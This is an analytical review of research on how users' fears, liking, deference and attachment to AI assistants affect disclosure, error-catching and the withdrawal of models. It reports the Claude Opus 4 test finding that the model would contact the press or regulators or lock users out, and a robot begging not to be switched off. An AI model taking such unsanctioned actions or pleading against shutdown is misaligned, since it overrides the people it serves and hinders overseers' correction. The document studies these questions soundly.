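Some people feel freer with AI interviewers. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 participants said they were more comfortable or more willing to share with a voice interviewer, and one said they did not feel "looked at...or judged". Others gave shallower answers because they felt no duty to keep a listener interested, and one disliked the idea that the system was monitoring everything. In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most people who answered a follow-up survey were at least as comfortable discussing topics such as crime and personal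 finances with an AI as with a human.

In a survey of 1,944 American adults reported by PPC Land (2026), 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from people close to them. DuckDuckGo, a search company that markets itself on privacy, ran the survey and benefits from alarm about such disclosures. The figure also doesn't measure what the same people keep from the chatbot.

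### Assistants that remember

Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, tested whether people are more guarded when they expect a chatbot to remember the conversation. Their 127 participants talked to a chatbot on two days, once about loneliness and once about hobbies. The chatbot presented itself to half of them as a friendly stranger who would forget the conversation, and to the rest as a companion who would remember it.

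People were less comfortable discussing loneliness with the companion (5.54 out of 7) than with the stranger (5.98). The gap was clear only when loneliness came up on the first day. People who had started with hobbies showed no significant difference in comfort, and they enjoyed talking about loneliness more with the companion.

The study found no significant difference in how honest people said they had been, but nearly everyone claimed to be very honest, so the scale could hardly have detected one. Answers about loneliness averaged 73 words with the companion and 86 with the stranger. The margin of error for the difference runs from about 30 fewer words with the companion to 3 more, so memory might make people hold back a lot or not at all. The stranger also promised not to judge, so the experiment can't separate the effect of forgetting from the effect of not judging.

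Some Claude models can also end a conversation with a persistently abusive user. No published study seems to have measured whether this makes other users more careful.

### The Claude Opus 4 controversy

In May 2025, many people heard that an AI assistant might report them. According to VentureBeat, the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman described on X how the company's new model, Claude Opus 4, would respond if it thought a user was doing something "egregiously immoral", such as faking data in a drug trial. He wrote that it would use command-line tools to contact the press or regulators, or try to lock the user out.

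Developers reacted angrily. One said he would never give the model access to his computer, and another asked why anyone would use a tool that might mistake a spicy mayonnaise recipe for something dangerous.

Bowman deleted the post, saying people were taking it out of context. He said the behaviour was not a new feature and was "not possible in normal usage". It had appeared, he said, in tests with unusually free access to tools and very unusual instructions. Anthropic's system card, the report it published with the model, lists similar conditions: serious wrongdoing by the user, access to a command line, and an instruction such as "take initiative". According to the card, earlier models did the same thing less readily.

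Someone using an ordinary chat window had little reason to worry, because the model couldn't contact anyone. But the system card advises users to be careful with such instructions, which suggests that a business could recreate the test conditions by accident. Bowman's reassurance also applies to fewer people as more give assistants access to their email.

The angry posts show what some developers said, but they don't show what users did next. No published study seems to have compared what people told Claude before and after the news. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret because the news came with a new model, which may have changed who used Claude and what they used it for.

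### Who the user is afraid of

Users may hold things back because they fear the assistant's character, or because they fear the company, employer or government behind it. Chiu and Foote (2026), in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, found both fears among 15 users of companion apps such as Replika. Some worried that certain revelations would change how the companion responded to them. But most of their precautions, such as using fake names and withholding photos, protect them from a company and wouldn't affect a companion's opinion of them. One participant said their privacy concerns were about "mostly the company behind it". Several worried more about the company losing their conversations than about it collecting too much.

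These were mostly people who already confided in a companion, so the study would have missed anyone too wary to start.

In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), nine participants worried about government access to chats about reproductive health, including abortion. One said that "AI knows that it's [abortion] not legal here", which could express fear of the assistant, the authorities or both. Chinese women in *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026) discovered that the app Soul was monitoring their intimate chats with an AI boyfriend. The character's sudden rejections followed state rules, but a user could easily mistake them for coldness.

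People who worry about privacy don't necessarily hold back. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive, but their behaviour did not match their concern. About half of respondents to *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public*, a survey by the marketing site Exploding Topics, had told AI something they would not tell a human. Only 22% of those who used AI at work were uncomfortable with the prospect of employer oversight. That figure is weak evidence, and it doesn't measure what monitored employees leave out.

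Fear of an institution can have a large effect on what people disclose, though. Lucas and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which soldiers who answered a health questionnaire anonymously reported two to four times as many mental health symptoms as soldiers overall did on the official version. The anonymous respondents had volunteered, which may have inflated the difference, but it is still much larger than any effect researchers have found for a machine's manner.

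Each fear needs a different remedy.

| Whom the user fears | What they might leave out | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant | Criticism, or anything that might provoke it | A less touchy manner, and a place to complain that the assistant can't see |
| The company | Names, photos, health problems | Storing chats for less time and not training on them |
| The employer | Their own mistakes, complaints about managers | Written limits on who may read the logs and why |
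| The state | Anything that might be illegal | Collecting less data, or running the model on the user's own device |

Giving the assistant a gentler voice won't reassure someone who fears a police request for their chats. Some privacy remedies also make oversight harder, because a developer can't study conversations it doesn't keep.

A researcher could find out which fear is at work by extending the no-memory check from the experiment on manners and promising another random group of users that no one at their company will read the conversation. Both promises must be true. Cox and colleagues told some participants that the chatbot would not retain their conversations, but the researchers kept the messages to count words and fix faults. Users who discover such a practice will have less reason to believe the next promise.

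### What developers never see

Self-censorship hides how an assistant behaves in the situations users avoid. Suppose an assistant responds to one in every hundred hostile messages by threatening the user, and a team of testers plans to send it 300 hostile messages. They have a 95% chance of seeing at least one threat (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If they soften 200 of the messages because they don't like to provoke it, the chance falls to 63%, though they will still report sending 300 messages.

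Outside testers may also soften their messages for fear of losing their accounts, now that Anthropic enforces a ban on sustained abuse of its models. This fear is unrelated to the assistant's character, and the company could remove it by exempting approved testers.

Users can hide the cause of a failure even when they report the failure. The employee with the warning letter might complain that the assistant's advice was useless, but send the developer a version of the chat that leaves out any mention of drinking. If the assistant gives bad advice only when alcohol comes up, the developer will rerun the edited chat, get a good answer and close the complaint.

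Some evidence also suggests that people don't take a machine's disapproval very seriously. Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2025, *Observe, Ask, Intervene*) tested an AI co-host that privately told people when they were talking too much in video meetings. The people it criticized explained the criticism away. But they had no reason to expect consequences, and an assistant that could report them might be harder to ignore.

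### A list experiment

People may be embarrassed to admit that they are afraid of upsetting a chatbot. A *list experiment* lets them report this fear without anyone learning that they have it. The researcher randomly divides people into two groups and gives each group a list of statements. People say how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones.

One group gets four harmless statements, such as "I have used an assistant to plan a meal". The other gets the same four plus a fifth, "I have avoided telling an assistant it was wrong because of how it might react". Because the lists are assigned at random, the harmless statements should add the same amount to both averages, so any difference comes from the fifth statement.

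With invented numbers, suppose the averages are 1.80 and 2.05:

share who have held back = 2.05 − 1.80 = 0.25, or 25%

If each group has 500 people and the answers have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is √(1/500 + 1/500), or 0.063. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the true share could be from about 13% to 37%.

A list experiment hides each person's answer, which makes its estimate less precise. If the researcher asked all 1,000 people directly and 25% said yes, the interval would be about 22% to 28%. Narrowing the list experiment's interval to five points either side would take almost 3,100 people per group. The researcher could also narrow it without recruiting more people by choosing harmless statements that rarely go together, because most people's totals will then be similar. If that cut the standard deviation of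 the totals to 0.7, the interval with 500 people per group would shrink to about 16% to 34%.

After people in the four-statement group have given their totals, the researcher can also ask them the sensitive question directly. If 10% say yes, compared with 25% by the list method, many of those who censor themselves may be too embarrassed to admit it. The 15-point gap would be uncertain, with a range of roughly 2 to 28 points.

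Several things can go wrong:

- **The total gives people away.** Someone for whom all five statements are true can't hide it, and may answer four. At least one harmless statement should be true of very few people, and another of nearly everyone, so that hardly anyone's total is five or zero.
- **Careless answers look like fear.** People who pick a number at random will average 2 on the short list and 2.5 on the long one. If a tenth of people do this, the estimate will be about 5% even if nobody has ever held back. A third group can check for this with a fifth statement that is true of no one.
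- **The sensitive statement is vague.** "How it might react" could mean that the assistant would sulk, but also that it would apologise for three paragraphs. Someone who keeps quiet to avoid a tedious apology isn't afraid.
- **People may not know.** Secrecy helps people who are embarrassed, but not those who hold back without noticing. The participants in the 1990s politeness experiments sincerely denied being polite to computers.

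To separate the fears, the researcher could give each additional group a different fifth statement, ending "because it might hold it against me", "because the company might read it" or "because my employer might see it". Each version needs its own 500 people, but all of them can be compared with the same four-statement group.

The list experiment estimates how many people have ever held back, but not how often they do so or whether a particular temperament causes it. To test the effect of temperament, a researcher could randomly assign people a touchy or a plain assistant for a few weeks, then run the list experiment in both groups, asking only about that period. If 25% held back with the touchy assistant and 10% with the plain one, a study with 500 people per list would probably miss the difference. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 1,400 people for each of the four lists,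 or 5,600 in all.

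## Testing whether liking or deference makes users accept bad output

Users who tell an assistant everything can still accept bad work from it. Suppose an assistant makes a table of deadlines with a wrong date in it, and an employee sends the table to colleagues. The employee may have read the table and missed the mistake, noticed it and let it pass, or never looked. Liking the assistant or deferring to it could lead to any of these, but the remedies differ. Better tools can help people see errors, and a private way to object can help people who keep quiet, but neither helps much when someone never looks.

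### Telling blindness from reluctance

Seeded errors alone can't show whether users missed an error or noticed it but didn't object. If reviewers flag 70 of 100 flawed outputs from a neutral assistant and 50 of 100 from a warm one, they may have noticed fewer of the warm assistant's errors or objected to fewer of those they noticed. A researcher must also measure how often reviewers object to error-free outputs to distinguish the two.

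*Signal detection theory* combines the two measurements. It assumes that each output gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it is, and that the reviewer flags the output when this impression passes a threshold. Flawed outputs seem more wrong on average, but some sound outputs look dubious and some flawed ones look fine. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how far apart flawed and sound outputs seem to the reviewer. (It differs from the *d* that compares two groups' averages.) The *criterion*, written c, is where the threshold lies. It is zero when the threshold is halfway between the average sound output and the average flawed one, and positive when the reviewer needs a stronger impression than that before flagging an output.

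If H is the share of flawed outputs that the reviewer flags and F is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

Suppose reviewers judge 100 flawed and 100 sound outputs. Under a neutral persona they flag 70 and 20. Since z(0.70) = 0.524 and z(0.20) = −0.842, d′ is 0.524 + 0.842, or 1.37, and c is −½ × (0.524 − 0.842), or 0.16. A warm persona might change these figures in two ways:

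| Persona and effect | Flawed outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70 | 20 | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Warm, reviewers object less | 50 | 8 | 1.41 | 0.70 |
| Warm, reviewers see less | 50 | 20 | 0.84 | 0.42 |

Reviewers catch 50 errors under both versions of the warm persona, so only the false alarms distinguish the two. If false alarms drop from 20 to 8, reviewers can still tell good work from bad about as well as before, but they object less. If false alarms stay at 20, reviewers have become worse at telling good work from bad. The criterion, c, also rises in this case, even though they flag sound work as often as before, because the midpoint from which researchers measure c has moved. Researchers should therefore check d′ before concluding from a higher c that reviewers are more reluctant to object.

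Reviewers who object less can make fewer mistakes overall. If only 100 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, reviewers with the neutral assistant will miss 30 flaws and raise 180 false alarms, while those with the warm one, who object less, will miss 50 flaws but raise only 72 false alarms. The neutral persona is the better choice only if a missed flaw is more than about five times as harmful as a false alarm. That is easily true of a wrong drug dose, but perhaps not of a clumsy sentence.

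Reviewers with a high criterion may be keeping their doubts to themselves to spare the assistant's feelings, or they may want more evidence before they call a likeable assistant wrong. To find out which, the researcher can have a random half of the reviewers flag errors on a private form. If their flags rise back towards 70 and 20, the other reviewers were holding back. If their flags stay near 50 and 8, the warm persona has changed what reviewers count as an error.

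With 100 outputs of each kind, the study would clearly detect the increased reluctance, since the criterion rises by 0.54, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.26 to 0.83. But the interval for the change in d′ would run from about −0.54 to 0.62, so the researcher couldn't rule out harm to discernment. Even the fall from 1.37 to 0.84 would just miss statistical significance. To measure the change in d′ to within 0.2 either way, the researcher would need about 830 flawed and 830 sound outputs per persona, and actually more, because judgements by the same person tend to be alike.

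The formula fails when a reviewer flags every flawed output or no sound ones, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. The usual fix is to add 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of outputs, for flawed and sound outputs separately, before calculating the share flagged in each group.

### How people treat a machine's advice

People deferred to machines long before machines had personalities they could like. *Automation bias* is the tendency to adopt automated advice without checking it independently. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed automation bias, and the related habit of complacency, to how people divide their attention. A busy pilot may accept a display's advice because there are other things to watch, without feeling anything towards the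 display. An experiment on a warm assistant therefore needs a neutral one for comparison, since people will accept some of the neutral one's mistakes too.

Users also accept bad output without liking the assistant when they know too little about the topic to check it. These are often the users who most need the answer. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* points out that people who know a topic well can easily spot nonsense from a language model, while those who don't are more likely to overlook it.

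Experiments on advice usually follow what *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the judge-advisor framework, in which a "judge" receives advice and decides what to do with it. When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who guesses that a job will take 40 hours, hears 60 from the assistant and settles on 50 has moved halfway toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. When the answer is a choice, researchers look at cases where the person and the AI at first disagree. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses the *switch rate*, the share of those cases in which the person changes to the AI's answer. It measures over-reliance by how often people switch when the AI is wrong, and under-reliance by how often they don't switch when it is right.

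A high weight or switch rate shows influence, which is harmless if the advice is good. Oversight depends on how much more often people adopt good advice than bad, and the difference seems to be small. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people about skin lesions, colonoscopies, deepfakes, online reviews, news headlines and rearrests. When the AI disagreed with people, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Using these rates as H and F respectively gives a d′ of only about 0.43, though this is rough because it comes from averages over ten datasets.

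People in these studies erred mostly by ignoring good advice. This doesn't show that chatbot users are too sceptical, because someone who asks a chatbot for a table of deadlines usually has no opinion to defend, unlike someone who has already decided that a mole is harmless.

Berger and colleagues also tested a procedure that could remove the influence of an assistant's manner from the review. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. In a simulation using existing judgements, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. But it was worse at catching the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, while people who were shown wrong advice that contradicted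 their own view rejected it 80% of the time. The procedure was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. It needs the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It is worth considering for an employer who mainly wants correct decisions, but is unlikely to help much if the main aim is to find the AI's faults.

### People who always check and people who never do

Whether people check an assistant's answers seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. In an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six hard factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. They could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

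Most participants either consulted ordinary websites on all six questions (82 people) or never did (63 people). Some of the 63 used another AI tool or questioned the chatbot further, and only 13% of participants did nothing beyond reading its answer. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to look elsewhere. Whether the chatbot was right or warm made no detectable difference to whether people checked.

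The figure of 63 may understate how common it is never to look, because the researchers removed people who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. These people seemed not to be trying, so removing them was sensible for data quality, but outside an experiment they are among the users a developer should worry about most.

Skipping the check also distorts the signal detection figures. Suppose reviewers flag 70% of the flawed outputs and 20% of the sound ones they read, whether the assistant is warm or neutral, but accept 30% of the warm assistant's outputs unread. They will flag 49 of 100 flawed outputs and 14 of 100 sound ones from the warm assistant, which gives a d′ of 1.06 and a c of 0.55. A researcher would conclude that the warm assistant had made them less discerning and more reluctant to flag outputs, when they had only skipped some of the reading.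 A study should therefore record whether reviewers opened each output and its source, and calculate d′ and c with and without the outputs they skipped.

However, opening a source doesn't guarantee a good check. In the same experiment, visiting more AI sources predicted higher accuracy, but visiting more ordinary websites did not. The researchers chose questions that many websites answer misleadingly, so web searches may do better on ordinary questions.

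### Warm and polite assistants

*The Decision to Verify* also tested whether warmth affects what people accept. Half the participants used a chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to "dive in" further. The other half got the same facts in a neutral tone. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer (*p* = 0.030), enough to raise a 50% chance of agreeing to about 67%.

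The effect on correct answers was almost the same size, with the odds of agreement about 1.9 times as high, although it just missed significance (*p* = 0.057). This similarity suggests that people became more willing to agree with whatever the chatbot told them, as in the invented example where reviewers object less. If warmth had made them worse at telling right answers from wrong, agreement with the wrong ones should have risen more. But the margins of error are too wide to rule out a sizeable loss of that ability, and the effect on all answers combined was not significant either (*p* = 0.077).

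The chatbot's warmth did not significantly reduce participants' accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could easily pick another wrong one. Measuring agreement, accuracy or objections can give different results, so it matters which of them a study measured.

Formal politeness may have the opposite effect. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2025), in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave 120 students a difficult 30-question quiz with help from a simulated chatbot, which answered 21 questions correctly and made up plausible answers to the other nine. The chatbot was neutral with some students and used polite phrases such as "With respect" with others. The researchers counted accepting a correct answer as a "hit" and accepting an invented one as a "false alarm", so a higher criterion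 means students were more cautious about accepting the chatbot's answers, not more reluctant to object.

Students who used the polite chatbot were more cautious than those who used the neutral one, and slightly better at telling its correct answers from its made-up ones. Pak and colleagues report a sensitivity of 0.80 for the polite version and 0.79 for the neutral one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They describe the effect as modest.

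The real effect was probably larger. The paper gives the polite group's hit rate as 62% and its false-alarm rate as 20%. If those were shares of the 21 correct and nine invented answers, the group could have scored at most 67% on the quiz, but it scored 69%. The rates make sense as shares of all 30 questions. On that reading, students accepted about 90% of both chatbots' correct answers, along with 83% of the neutral chatbot's invented answers and 67% of the polite one's. Their d′ would then be about 0.40 with the neutral chatbot and 0.77 with the polite one. Both groups were also far from cautious, since they accepted most of the invented answers.

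Politeness may not have been the cause, though. An AI tool rewrote the answers to make them polite, and the paper's example of a polite fabrication ends with the claim that the matter "warrants polite further inquiry". That odd phrasing could make readers suspicious. Students also found the polite version more mentally demanding, so they may have read stilted sentences more carefully. The two experiments don't really contradict each other, because a chatbot that writes "with respect" in the style of an encyclopedia isn't warm in the way that one full of emojis is.

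Older research on polite machines is just as mixed. Pak and colleagues describe a 2004 flight-simulator study in which people performed about as well with polite but unreliable automation as with rude but reliable automation. They also describe a 2023 study in which people performed better when more advanced automation was less polite, possibly because they were readier to rely on it. In *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*, politeness improved people's opinion of a mobile robot but did not significantly change their opinion of a correctly working robot arm. People's opinions of a robot are also a poor guide to whether they catch its mistakes.

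*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), one of the larger experiments, found no detectable effect of warmth on decisions. Its 407 participants read that experts wanted an invented city to set aside a risk budget for a flood barrier. They approved or rejected the budget, discussed it with an assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again. The assistant was either warm or neutral, and either tied its explanations to the person's job and hobbies or didn't. It used the same arguments every time.

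In every version, 54% to 60% of those who had approved the budget later rejected it. Neither warmth nor personal explanations made a detectable difference. The plain, neutral assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most, which was another measure of persuasion. Warmth by itself made that drop about 7 points smaller on a 100-point scale, perhaps because praise and emojis made the assistant seem less competent or too keen to persuade.

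This is evidence against the idea that people simply do what a likeable assistant wants. It is weaker evidence on whether people accept errors, because the budget question had no right answer. It also doesn't show that people deferred to the assistant because it was an AI. No group heard the same arguments from a human, and many people might have changed their minds after hearing only one side's rebuttal from anyone.

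An agreeable assistant can also mislead people who never notice its manner. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on problems with a more sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Most couldn't tell the two styles apart, and they attributed differences between the replies to the task or to how they had phrased their prompts. Any harm to those users came from what the chatbot endorsed, not from their adapting to a perceived temperament. Some who did notice the agreeableness became more suspicious, and one said they would "rather have the chatbot be rude".

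Apart from the two older studies of rude or less polite automation, these experiments tested pleasant or neutral manners. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people catch fewer errors when they find an assistant touchy or intimidating.

### Confidence, explanations and warnings

How confident an assistant sounds also affects whether users accept its output. *Personalized to Persuade* cites an experiment in which people agreed less with an AI search tool when it expressed uncertainty in the first person. Lower agreement is useful only if it occurs mainly on wrong answers. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, describe research by Steyvers and colleagues that comes closer to testing this. When the confidence expressed in a model's explanations matched its actual confidence, people became better at telling its correct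 answers from its incorrect ones, which is a gain in d′ in signal detection terms.

Many other measures seem to shift the criterion instead. According to Blanchard and colleagues, Bo and colleagues gave 400 people advice on logic problems and numerical estimates. The advice came with a disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or in a form that made people work out the answer themselves. Each measure reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some settings, but they generally didn't help people rely on the AI at the right times. Some people became more confident after relying on it badly. In another trial, the standard warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students took its advice on diagnoses.

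Specific help in spotting errors works better. People relied less on incorrect answers when the assistant gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself, but explanations alone made them rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. In three tasks, people also detected more errors after reading a description of where the AI tends to fail. A company worried about its assistant's charm might therefore do more good by telling users where it tends to fail than by making it colder.

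Most of this research can't show why people accept bad output. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). Nearly all of the 18 studies they list measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly. Liu and colleagues instead logged the behaviour of 77 people while a chatbot gave them plausible falsehoods. Those who relied on it too much often pasted whole paragraphs and didn't read the task properly, but they also sometimes hesitated over a falsehood and accepted it anyway. So in one session, people can accept some output without examining it and other output despite doubting it.

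### Users who submit to an assistant

Some users do much more than overlook mistakes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Claude might, for example, confirm a delusion, call a partner "toxic" or write a message for the user to send to an ex.

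One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations such as routine coding. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion and for four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely. Two of these factors bear on deference and liking:

- **Authority projection** means treating the AI as an authority whose guidance is superior or definitive. A moderate case might include "you know better than me", and a severe one "I submit to your wisdom completely".
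- **Attachment** means forming a strong emotional bond with the AI, for instance as a close friend or romantic partner. In severe cases, the user's identity is bound up with it ("I don't know who I am without you").

Sharma and colleagues say in their definition of attachment that it may increase the risk if users put pleasing the AI ahead of their own interests. This is close to placating, but they mention it as an example and don't count how many users did it.

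Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that severe authority projection occurred in about 1 in 3,900 conversations and severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200, or roughly 385 and 1,250 conversations in a sample of 1.5 million.

The figure for authority projection probably includes many users who weren't deferring at all. In the second most common pattern the classifier flagged, users made the AI call *them* "Master" or act as a servant, which is the reverse of what the researchers were looking for. Some cases were role-play, or code containing comments like "Problem solved, my master". Severe cases were also more than twice as common as moderate ones, which is odd for a scale of severity. The researchers checked the ratings against human labels, and over 95% fell within one level. But the scale has only four levels, and rating a "severe" case as "moderate" counts as close, so this check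 is weak evidence that the severe figures are right.

Among conversations with at least moderate potential for distortion, those with more severe authority projection or attachment more often showed signs that users had acted on distorted guidance. Of the four factors, these two had the strongest links to such signs. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. One cluster summary includes the phrases "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". These users seem to have had doubts and overridden them. Most users who had adopted false beliefs kept them, so they presumably never saw an error to object to.

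The link is a correlation, and it has several possible explanations besides attachment making people obey. Someone in a crisis may both cling to an assistant and act rashly. The study rated vulnerability too, but it compared each factor with the outcomes separately. Users might also become attached because they followed some advice and it seemed to work. Conversation length is another likely cause, since many of these conversations ran to dozens or hundreds of exchanges, which gave people more chances to express devotion and to mention what they did next. The same model rated the devotion and the consequences, so an emotional conversation could have raised both ratings.

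These results also come mostly from private life. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. The results are therefore weak evidence about an employee who likes an assistant and sends out a table of deadlines it made.

### What most users do with the output

For work, the Stanford study of ordinary Claude.ai conversations, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, is more reassuring. It sorts conversations by the stakes of the task and by the main thing the user did with the output. Users took the output without changing it in 21% of conversations about trivial, private tasks that are easy to undo, but in only 13% of those about high-stakes tasks, such as contracts and regulatory filings. Some of those users may have edited the text after leaving the chat.

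Users reworked the output to fit their own needs in 46% of conversations about trivial tasks and 60% of those about consequential tasks, the second-highest level of stakes. The share was 52% for high-stakes tasks, the highest level. Critical requests for specific changes peaked at 18%, on internal work with moderate stakes. Subtracting the other shares leaves only about 12% for such requests on high-stakes tasks. Requests for explanation rose from 11% on consequential tasks to 21% on high-stakes ones.

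That could be good or bad for oversight. Someone who asks an assistant to explain a contract clause it wrote may be checking the clause carefully. Or they may not understand it well enough to check it and be about to accept the assistant's explanation. Research on explanations suggests that the explanation would make them more trusting whether or not the clause is right.

Users can also rework an output without checking it. An employee might reorder a table, shorten its headings and add a logo but leave a wrong date in place. Another might check every date against the meeting notes, find no mistakes and use the table unchanged. The model that labelled the conversations had access to what users typed, so it could miss any checking they did by reading.

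Still, the two studies of Claude.ai together suggest that open submission accounts for very little of the output that people accept unchanged. Users accepted high-stakes output unchanged in 13% of conversations, about 500 times the rate of severe authority projection across Claude.ai. Most of these users must have had another reason, such as milder trust, lack of time, not knowing enough to object, or a good answer.

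## Judging whether attachment hinders the correction or withdrawal of a model

A user can reject a bad table, but to stop the fault from recurring, the developer has to change the model or withdraw it. Users who are fond of the model may object. Their attachment hinders oversight if it delays a correction or withdrawal, leads the developer to reverse one, or discourages the developer from attempting one.

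### Robots that ask people not to switch them off

Researchers first studied this reluctance with robots. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes planning a week and playing a question game with a small humanoid robot called Nao. Nao joked and talked about itself with some participants and stuck to the task with the rest. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao responded by begging about half of them not to and saying it was scared.

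Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who didn't hear it. The difference is 28 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 42. Eight of the 14 who left it on said they felt sorry for it, and six said they didn't want to act against its will. Others gave reasons unrelated to sympathy, such as having a free choice or being afraid of doing something wrong.

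The robot's plea, rather than its friendly manner, affected whether people left it on. People liked the sociable version more, and those who liked the robot more felt more stress afterwards, but they were not significantly more likely to leave it on. With only 14 refusals, however, the study could have missed a moderate effect. Among those who did switch off a pleading robot, people who had met the businesslike version hesitated for 14 seconds on average, compared with 6 seconds for the sociable one, which looks more like surprise than affection.

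Nao's users were allowed, but not ordered, to switch it off. In contrast, Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time 'killing' robots* describes a 2007 experiment in which a scientist stood by and made participants switch off a cat-like robot that begged for its life. All of them eventually did, but according to Horstmann and colleagues, they hesitated three times as long if the robot had been agreeable or intelligent during an earlier game. So a robot's likeability may delay people in switching it off without preventing them from doing so.

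The way a machine shuts down also affects how people feel about it. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) reports an experiment in which 40 students sorted screws while an industrial robot arm appeared to watch, then switched it off. When the motors cut out, 17 of 20 students described the arm in terms such as "dying". When the arm slowly folded up first, 17 of 20 used neutral terms such as "going to sleep".

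Nobody seems to have run a switch-off experiment with a language model. Such an experiment would be weak evidence about retiring one anyway, because a company makes that decision and its users can only protest. The best evidence on such protests comes from the case of GPT-4o.

### How OpenAI retired GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch presentation. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

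In late September, after the service was restored, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could override a user's choice of model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had promised "plenty of notice". Posts under the hashtag peaked around the retirement, but OpenAI went ahead. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that business and education customers could keep using the model inside custom chatbots until 3 April, and that developers could still use it through OpenAI's API. Wu adds that the most recent version still available there dates from November 2024.

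The protest therefore won paying users about six more months of access, but not permanent access. OpenAI says that the feedback also "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to controls for warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI gave users longer notice of some later retirements (30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*), which may or may not have been a response to the complaints.

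The delay may have made some users less safe. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o partly by reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance", so GPT-4o may have harmed some of the people who fought to keep it. In November 2025, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model". But OpenAI could have refused to bring the model back.

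This was also a routine replacement, so it is weak evidence of how attachment would affect an emergency withdrawal. OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic April 2025 update three days after launch, before users had much time to become attached to it.

OpenAI justified the final retirement partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The figure seems to include free users, who no longer had the choice, so it understates demand. Even 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million users.

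### What the campaigners wanted

Attachment was a common reason for wanting GPT-4o back, but users had other reasons too. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the campaign. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment and 13% described depending on the model for work or other tasks; both figures include the 6% that did both. One user had named the assistant Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another described losing a creative partner as "a huge blow to business".

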